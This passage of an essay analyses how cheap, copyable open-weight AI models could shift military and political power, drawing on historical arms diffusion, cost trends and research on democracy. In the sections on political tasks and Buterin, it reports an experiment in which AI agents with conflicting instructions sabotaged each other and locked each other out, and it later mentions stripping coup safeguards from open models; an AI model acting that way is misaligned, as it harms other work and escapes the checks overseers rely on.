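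Agents can help with the repairs too. If they cut the time for each check to half an hour and each repair to five hours, the same engineers could deal with 10,000 reports in 25 weeks. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, so a well-organized developer can handle hundreds in a month. Pesoli and colleagues worry more about open-source projects, whose maintainers often lack the money and staff to keep up.

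Attackers can benefit from any delay between finding a flaw and installing the repair. They may need only one flaw they can exploit, so finding ten times as many is usually less than ten times as useful to them. Defenders have to fix as many flaws as they can, so they gain more from extra agents than attackers do, as long as they have people to review the repairs.

### Military and political tasks

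Many intelligence and administrative tasks are easy to divide among agents. Agents can translate captured documents, search satellite pictures for vehicles or compare tax returns with bank records. They could also write a different political message for each of a million voters, although voters would still have limited time to read.

However, extra copies can run out of useful work. Suppose an intelligence agency records a million ten-minute phone calls a day, with transcripts of about 2,000 tokens each. Kimi K3 could read them all for about $6,000 a day at OpenRouter's price of $3 per million tokens. A small country could afford this, and a rival with a hundred times as many computers would learn little more from the same calls. If the copies wrongly marked one call in a thousand as suspicious, human analysts would also have 1,000 false alarms to check every day.

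More agents also cannot make up for missing data. They cannot locate a submarine that no sensor has detected, or identify an insurgent if nobody in the village will talk. A large state may have an advantage in these tasks because it has more satellites and informers, even if both sides have enough computers.

Factories and physical tests limit how much running more copies helps with weapons. Suppose it takes 10 days to redesign a drone's software and 20 days to get new parts and test them. A thousand agents might finish the software in an hour, but the new drone would still take 20 days. Agents that fly drones also need aircraft, so a country that could run many agents but build few drones would soon run out.

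Too many agents can also overload shared equipment. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competed to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. They sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Political decisions require people to agree. Agents could draft a hundred peace proposals overnight, but both governments would still have to accept the same one. A government could save time by letting agents make more of the decisions, but its ministries might give them conflicting orders. Anthropic tested a similar situation by telling three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language. With every model it tested, the agents began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents still reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

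## How copied AI models differ from guns, railways and battleships

An open-weight AI model is much easier to copy than a cannon or a battleship, and the cost of running one has fallen far faster than the price of guns ever did. Both differences help small users, but large users can download the same models and pay the same lower prices. The largest developers may also have better models that they never release.

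### Copying models and renting computers

A state that wanted 10,000 muskets had to pay for the iron and labour in every one, whereas 10,000 copies of a model cost little more than the hard drives that store them. Once the weights are public, the supplier cannot withhold them in a crisis the way Britain withheld the Ottoman battleships. A government would also find them hard to suppress the way the Tokugawa shoguns suppressed gunmaking.

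Free copying also removes one advantage of size, because states that copy a model don't have to pay to train it. Suppose that a large state has $10 billion to spend on AI, a small one has $1.1 billion, and training a good model costs $1 billion. If each trains its own, they have $9 billion and $100 million left to run it, a ratio of 90 to 1. If both download a free model, the ratio is about 9 to 1. At λ = 1, the free model raises the small state's chance of winning a contest from about 1% to 10%.

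Computers are also less specialized than fortresses. Siena could not rent walls for a month or use them for something else afterwards, but a GPU can translate captured documents one week and help design medicines the next. Renting the 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example for a week would cost about $25 million, which a small state could afford for one urgent task if the owner was still willing to rent to it.

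Some earlier military technology could also switch between civilian and military use. The trains that carried conscripts to the frontier in 1870 carried coal and passengers in peacetime, and England used converted merchant ships against the Spanish Armada. In both cases the country with more civilian equipment had more to draw on in a war. The same would apply to a government that could take over the data centres on its territory, and most of the world's AI computers are in the United States.

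### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. English pistols, by contrast, took 150 years to become 64% cheaper relative to wages.

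The cost of a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models write many more tokens before they answer, which offsets the lower price per token.

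These studies partly measure different things. People satisfied with last year's results can pay far less by switching to a small new model, while people who always want the best results may keep paying about the same. Leaving out tests whose answers may have leaked into training data also changes Zhu's estimate by more than half.

Falling prices lower the entry cost. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. If that cost followed the trend that Roodman and Bye found, it would fall to about $77 a year later, which many more people could afford. But the same fall would let a richer rival run 13 times as many copies for the same money. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a similar point about companies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). He argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because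 those developers' own models are also becoming cheaper to run.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes the same pattern in training. Better chips and algorithms let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and let every developer reach a higher level on the same budget (the performance effect).

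Suppose three developers spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 respectively on each new model, and the amount of effective training a dollar buys grows tenfold every two years. Suppose also that a useful ability, such as finding software flaws, appears in any model with at least one unit of effective training.

| Budget per model | Now | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
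| $10 million | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| $100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

*Units of effective training in a worked example.*

The largest developer has the ability immediately, the second after four years and the smallest after eight. By then the largest has 10,000 times as much training as it started with, and may have discovered several more abilities that nobody else has.

Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that budgets stay constant, that all developers benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the models it has trained. The last assumption doesn't hold for open-weight models. If the largest developer releases its first model, the smallest gets the ability at once instead of waiting eight years. Release greatly speeds up the access effect, but it does not give small developers the means to train the next model.

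A lead in AI may be useful for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their better models to detect attacks by people with weaker ones. Even if models stopped improving, a large developer could run more copies, or faster ones. A lead would not protect against every threat. A very capable model of proteins might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

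### Whether modest models catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson make the opposite argument, that extra training brings smaller and smaller improvements, so cheap models eventually come close to expensive ones. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarizes their argument in a research brief, *AI* (2026).

In the example above, suppose a model with one unit of training gets 8% of questions wrong, and each hundredfold increase in training halves the error rate. After two such increases, the largest developer's error rate falls from 8% to 2%, and the smallest developer's falls from 32% to 8%. The smallest still makes four times as many errors, but the gap has shrunk from 24 percentage points to 6.

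Gundlach and colleagues' argument does not require constant budgets. They compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000. The first multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, while the second never spends more. With the error rates used here, the first developer would be 2.1 percentage points ahead after four years, 1.6 after eight and 0.9 after twelve. The lead grows at first and then shrinks, even though the first developer is spending several million times as much as the second by the twelfth year.

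Their assumption about spending was not far off. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though not all of that is for training.

The two sides disagree mainly about the value of better performance. Pilz and colleagues assume that better performance keeps adding value, although they accept that some tasks have a ceiling. Computers could already read more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly in the early 2000s, so a better model would have added little. Gundlach and colleagues treat shrinking gains as the rule, but they measure performance mainly by how well a model predicts its training data, which may not show how useful it is.

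Small differences in error rates can greatly affect success on long tasks. On a task that requires 100 steps without a mistake, an agent that fails on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one that fails on 0.1% succeeds 90% of the time. If both become ten times more reliable, their success rates rise to 90% and 99%, so the weaker agent has nearly caught up. But on a task of 1,000 steps, the rates are again 37% and 90%. Weaker models could therefore catch up on every existing task while the best models stay ahead on longer ones.

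Both sides also make an exception for direct competition. Pilz and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where being slightly faster than everyone else can be worth a lot. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the model with the growing budget might keep extending its lead in competitive games, at least until the players approach perfect play. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from synthetic data, which could take them beyond imitating people. These are large exceptions when it comes to military power, because an army cares less about how good its model is than about whether it is better than the enemy's.

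### The models that companies keep to themselves

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models, although the gap depends on the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged about three months. A year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work, and its weights came out about six weeks after Opus 5.5. By mid-November 2026, two newer closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch AI's general index of AI ability.

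Companies also use models they have not yet released, which can help them build the next ones. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and suggest what to try next. If this speeds up research, a company with a slightly better private model may extend its lead over its competitors.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not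 explain it.

Outsiders would find this speed-up hard to see from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models could also fit a single jump in progress with Mythos, with the old pace otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold and makes the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

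The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of research. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

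Suppose a leading company is three months ahead of an open-weight developer, and then AI makes the leading company's research twice as fast. If the open-weight developer continues at the old pace, it will be 15 months behind after a year. But the open-weight developer can use AI in its research too. If that makes it 1.5 times as fast, it will be only nine months behind.

The redactions suggest that Anthropic considers its research methods, as well as its weights, worth protecting. When a company releases a model, it usually keeps most of its training data and failed experiments to itself. A state that copies the model is therefore in a similar position to one that bought a battleship from Britain without learning how to build one. Japan learned by sending engineers to Vickers.

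A company's lead in AI research would give a state a military advantage only if the government had access to the company's private models, good uses for them and enough computers. The leading companies already have plenty of computers. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that they have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, which would leave them far ahead even if everyone had the same model.

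### Buterin on the limits to large organizations

Large organizations have often wasted part of their advantage. In 1870 the French army had plenty of trains but sent regiments to the frontier without their reservists, and the Hanseatic towns could not agree on who should pay to defend their conquests. AI agents could reduce such waste by reading every report, tracking every shipment and applying the same policy in every office. They could also let a government rely less on officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders.

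Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, builds a broader argument on this idea in his essay *Balance of Power* (2025). If economies of scale let an organization with twice the resources make more than twice as much progress, its lead grows every year, and eventually it could dominate everyone else. He thinks two things used to prevent this. Large organizations suffered from internal conflicts and slow communication, and their ideas spread to smaller rivals when employees changed jobs or competitors took their products apart.

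A modest amount of copying can outweigh a considerable advantage in growth. Suppose one company is worth 200 and another 100, and they grow by 10% and 8% in a year. They are then worth 220 and 108, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.04. But if the smaller company also gains a tenth of the gap between them by copying, it is worth about 119, and the ratio falls to 1.85.

Buterin worries that both protections are weakening. Automation lets a few people do what used to take thousands, so large organisations have fewer internal problems. Companies can also sell access to a product without letting customers study or change it, so people can use the technology without learning how to make it.

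His main remedy is to make technology spread faster. He points to the European Union's rule that phones must use a common charging socket, and to bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax that is higher for more closed products and zero for companies that share their technology. He would let outsiders build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, such as a different app for the same social network. Because spreading powerful technology can be dangerous, he also supports defensive technologies, such as better computer security and protection against pandemics.

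Open-weight models are a good example of what Buterin wants, but they also show the limits of his remedies. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a study group's discussion, mentions the limits of applying "software thinking" to physical things. A government can require a company to publish a file or open an interface that everyone can then use, but publishing a chip's design does not give anyone a chip factory or the electricity for a data centre. If computers are the scarce resource needed to use the models, making models more open could increase the advantage of whoever owns the most computers, as Bostrom argued in 2017.

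His premise about growth is also open to dispute. If extra spending on AI brings diminishing gains, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a larger organization may not extend its lead even without copying. AI agents can also recreate the problems they are supposed to solve, as Anthropic found when agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged each other's work. So far there is much more evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks than that it makes a ministry or an army easier to run.

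### Horowitz, and Ding and Dafoe, on military adoption

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz expected AI's effect on the balance of power to depend on where the useful military applications came from. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, because people can build it into many different things, and described two ways it could spread.

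If private companies lead the research and armies use much the same algorithms as shops and banks, other countries can copy new applications quickly, as they did with advances in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Being first then brings only a short advantage, and the gap narrows between the United States and China and among other countries.

In the second case, the most important applications come from military research and have no civilian equivalent, so they are harder to copy. The first armies to develop them keep their lead for longer, and an army that fails to adapt loses more. Horowitz added that advanced AI could "help the rich get richer" if it needed so much computing power that only the richest companies and countries could afford it.

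The evidence so far is mixed. Open-weight models have spread much as in his first scenario, while the ownership of computers fits his warning about the rich. A company that keeps its best model private fits neither scenario well, because the technology is commercial but does not spread, and the government that benefits may be the one with authority over the company.

In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study general-purpose technologies, which eventually change most of the economy. They argue that such technologies affect war broadly but slowly, and partly indirectly. Electricity, their main case, gave navies searchlights and radio, and also made the factories that supplied them more productive. In their view, armies gain most when they can draw on a strong industrial base in the new technology. They place less weight on how quickly armies can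 copy a particular application.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory focuses on whether an army has the money and flexibility to reorganize, while Ding and Dafoe's argument focuses on the civilian economy. An army cannot make much use of electricity in a country with few electricians, however good its generals are. By the same logic, a country would gain little from downloading Kimi K3 if hardly anyone there could connect it to tax records, radar stations or factory machines.

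This favours states with skilled workforces, which are not always large. A small country with many engineers could make better use of the same model than a much bigger country with few. Ukraine's software industry helped it adapt drones within about three years, faster than the case of electricity would suggest. But a large country with equally good engineers would still have more of them.

Unlike electricity, AI can supply some of the skill needed to use it, which could weaken Ding and Dafoe's argument. An AI agent can write much of the software needed to put AI to use, and it can explain to an inexperienced engineer what went wrong. If agents can supply enough of the missing skill, countries without many engineers would catch up faster, and all countries would then need computers more than engineers.

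## Mass armies, popular bargaining power and automated forces

If AI agents can replace scarce engineers, they might eventually replace soldiers and taxpayers too. That could change the balance of power within states as well as between them. Many social scientists argue that governments that needed millions of people to fight and pay taxes had to offer them something in return, such as votes, welfare or heavier taxes on the rich.

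### Andreski's participation ratio and Orwell's cheap weapons

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed measuring this need by the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses for war. The ratio was close to 10% in Serbia in 1914. Where a few knights do most of the fighting, they can live off everyone else, but a ruler who has armed much of the population cannot easily ignore it. Andreski therefore expected a high ratio to reduce inequality.

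Andreski did not think large armies were always good for ordinary people. History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) explains that he also expected them to make society more hierarchical. By 1954 he thought organized armed forces had a growing advantage over unarmed civilians.

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that, as a general rule, the common people have a chance when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, while expensive weapons lead to despotism. He called muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical ones. Because the atomic bomb was so expensive, he feared that two or three huge states would divide the world, each safe from the others and from its own people.

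Orwell accepted that his rule had exceptions. English longbowmen beat French knights in the fourteenth century without gaining the vote, and Japan's unifiers conquered the country with cheap muskets, then took them away from the farmers.

### Mass war and taxes on the rich

Progressive taxes take a larger share of high incomes than of low ones. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that researchers who attribute these taxes to democracy have overlooked the role of mass war. Many people thought that if poor men had to risk their lives, the rich should at least pay more of the war's cost. According to *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of their later book, this argument lost its force as memories of the world wars faded, and supporters of high taxes were put on the defensive.

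Other research on tax rates supports the same conclusion. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez found that top income tax rates rose substantially after wars in which more than 2% of the population served, and that the increases outlasted the wars. Marginal Revolution reproduced her summary in *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

But mass wars also left governments with enormous debts, and governments may have taxed the rich because the rich had the money. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing places within Britain, which shared the same national debt. Using the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War, Tchaouchev estimated what share of conscripts had died in each constituency in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point of conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about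 0.47 points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from the worst-hit places were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and this difference was larger among Conservatives.

The effect is fairly small. In Tchaouchev's simulations, a death rate about three points higher would have given the left 91 more seats over seven general elections, or about 13 per election. Tchaouchev also accepts that debt probably contributed to the new taxes. War deaths do not always help the left. Tchaouchev cites research on Germany that found more support for the extreme right in places that had lost more men.

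*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020), a study of up to 18 countries, found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If AI made the owners of computers much richer, they would be better able to resist such taxes. Yagil Levy, who studies armies and society, counts the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect how easily a group can turn military service into rights.

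### Conscript armies without democracy

Many dictatorships have had large conscript armies. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War and remained a one-party state. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) found that Marxist governments tended to keep more soldiers per 1,000 people than other governments. Eritrea, which has never held a national election, ranks first in the world in IndexMundi's *Armed forces personnel (% of total labor force)*, at 12.4%.

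Conscripts have bargaining power only if enough of them can refuse orders together. In March 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on protesters and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. But Russia soon became a dictatorship again, so soldiers can bring down a ruler without gaining lasting rights.

Democracy also spread without mass armies. Britain gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, decades before it introduced conscription, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on democracy's causes. Besides the need for soldiers and war taxes, von Knebel emphasizes greater equality, which gave the rich less to fear from poor voters, and industry's need for educated workers.

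Von Knebel finds little connection between democracy and how many guns citizens own. Libyans had about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011. Even a failed rebellion can harm a ruler, so guns might still encourage concessions, but von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy.

### A test of Orwell's claim

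Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, recorded when countries adopted 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010. They found that weapons spread from western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. A dictator could therefore buy machine guns and aircraft long before the country had a large middle class to demand rights.

*The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, reports that autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median were only half as likely to become democracies as other autocracies with the same income per person. Resistance movements made democracy more likely only in countries whose weapons were no more advanced than their economies. Hariri and Wingender argue that modern weapons do more damage per dollar and per soldier, so rulers need less tax and fewer soldiers, and have less reason to grant rights in return.

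To separate cause from effect, *Jumping The Gun* used the weapons of nearby countries to predict each country's own, much as Onorato and colleagues did with railways. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated the analysis with more weight on recently adopted weapons, then left out one country, decade or region at a time. The main results largely held. However, in one check, the neighbours' weapons had statistically significant links with a country's income, trade and wars, any of which could also affect democracy. Sen, Maitra and Cameron caution that limited computing power forced them to simplify this check.

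The study also measures something different from Orwell's rule. According to Scientia, its 29 technologies include the breech-loading rifle, which Orwell considered a weapon of the people. Hariri and Wingender count the rifle as a means of repression once the government has it. Their results support the idea that advanced weapons help dictators, but do not show that cheap ones help citizens.

### Machines in place of soldiers and workers

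Suppose a government collects $90 billion a year in taxes on workers and $10 billion from a mine. A strike that halves workers' earnings would cost the government $45 billion, so it has good reason to offer concessions. If automated factories and data centres provide the $90 billion and workers only $10 billion, the same strike would cost it $5 billion.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that governments could come to depend less on their people for both taxes and armies. According to the essay, modern weapons have been so expensive that only governments with broad support could afford enough of them, but mass-produced smart weapons could make military strength less dependent on popularity. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and surveillance could make dissenters easier to find.

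One commenter objects that governments still have to control territory after winning a battle. The commenter argues that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. Another replies that a ruler who wants only the mine, and has robots to work it, may not need the population's cooperation. Who is right depends partly on how much violence a ruler would use.

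Mechanized armies have a poor record against guerrillas, which gives the objection some support, although AI surveillance might make it easier to tell insurgents from civilians.

In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, the economist Noah Smith predicts that autonomous drones will replace infantry because machines keep getting cheaper while people become more expensive. He expects war to depend more on capital and on knowing how to use AI. He notes that the supply of skilled human pilots currently limits how many drones an army can use at once.

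Even without robots, governments can avoid asking much of politically important groups. The historian Harold James noted in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Vladimir Putin relied on mercenaries, prisoners and people from outlying regions to fight in Ukraine, which spared the residents of Moscow and St Petersburg.

Von Knebel considers the automation of work and rising inequality a greater threat to democracy than the automation of armies. That seems right for countries that already have small professional forces, because their governments need far more taxpayers than soldiers. But the review largely leaves out some other influences on democracy, such as having democratic neighbours and experience of competitive politics, partly because they are harder to change. These might help democracies survive even if governments no longer needed most people's work.

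### Hadshar on power concentration without a coup

Rose Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that large projects have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could do work on this scale without persuading so many others to take part.

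In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described how this could make elections almost meaningless. In this scenario, political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising better state benefits. Voters are happy because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. AI companies provide most of the government's revenue, so the government has less reason to look after everyone else, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

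Almost everyone outside the small group would lose power in this scenario, including many people who are powerful today, so they would have good reason to stop it. Hadshar thinks they might fail because the change could happen too fast or be too hard to notice, or because some of them might be bought off with AI profits.

The scenario depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI had stopped improving at the end of 2025, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power. In *New 80k problem profile*, she also concedes that deliberate power grabs may be the most important route to concentrated power, since it is hard for one person to end up in charge any other way.

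### What open models would change for citizens

Suppose a government publishes 100,000 contracts a year, each about 20,000 tokens long. Kimi K3 could read them all for about $6,000 at OpenRouter's price, so even a small newspaper could search them for suspicious payments. Protesters could use a smaller model on a laptop to translate leaflets or plan a march, and no company could cut them off.

Governments can use the same models to watch their citizens. If ten million people each send and receive 5,000 tokens of messages a day, a government could use Kimi K3 to read all of them for about $150,000 a day. A government may be able to order phone companies to hand over the messages, but a newspaper usually sees only the contracts the government chooses to publish. Open models therefore help citizens more where the law forces governments to publish records and protects private messages.

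Hadshar wants the public to have AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and wants legislators, judges and journalists to have the best models. She also supports wider access to computing power. Open weights would help with the public tools but would not give anyone the best closed models.

Open models could also help people earn a living, for example by letting one person run a business that used to need ten employees. The government would then lose more tax revenue if people stopped cooperating. But if data centre owners can sell the same work, competition would push the price of that work down towards the cost of the computing. People would earn more than that only by adding something the model could not, such as physical skill or a customer's trust.

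None of this would make a ruler need citizens as soldiers or workers again. In the earlier example, open models might help strikers get the whole workforce to walk out instead of half, but the government would still lose only $10 billion of its $100 billion. Citizens would have to rely more on courts, elections and protests, which work only if the people who run the state or its machines respect them.

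### Engineers, suppliers and operators who could refuse

Automated forces still depend on people. Ukraine needs thousands of drone crews, and von Knebel does not expect drones to replace everyone who works in defence in the near future. Computers and weapons also need engineers, electricity and parts, often from foreign companies that a ruler cannot command. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* adds that rulers must delegate, which can create powerful subordinates with their own aims, and that AI would not settle who succeeds a ruler.

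These people could stop a ruler from doing something terrible, but they might use their power mainly for themselves. In 1622 the janissaries overthrew and killed the Ottoman sultan Osman II, who was thought to be planning to replace them. They protected their own position but won no new rights for the peasants.

A small group is also easier to buy off. A ruler with $5 billion could pay 10,000 specialists $500,000 each, but ten million conscripts only $500 each. If AI agents take over more of the engineering, there will be even fewer people to pay.

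Developers could try to build some of this ability to refuse into the machines. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes that military AI systems have safeguards against taking part in coups, including rules against attacking civilians and a requirement that several people independently approve extreme actions. A government using an open-weight model could retrain it to remove these safeguards without asking the developer, but it would still need engineers willing to do so.
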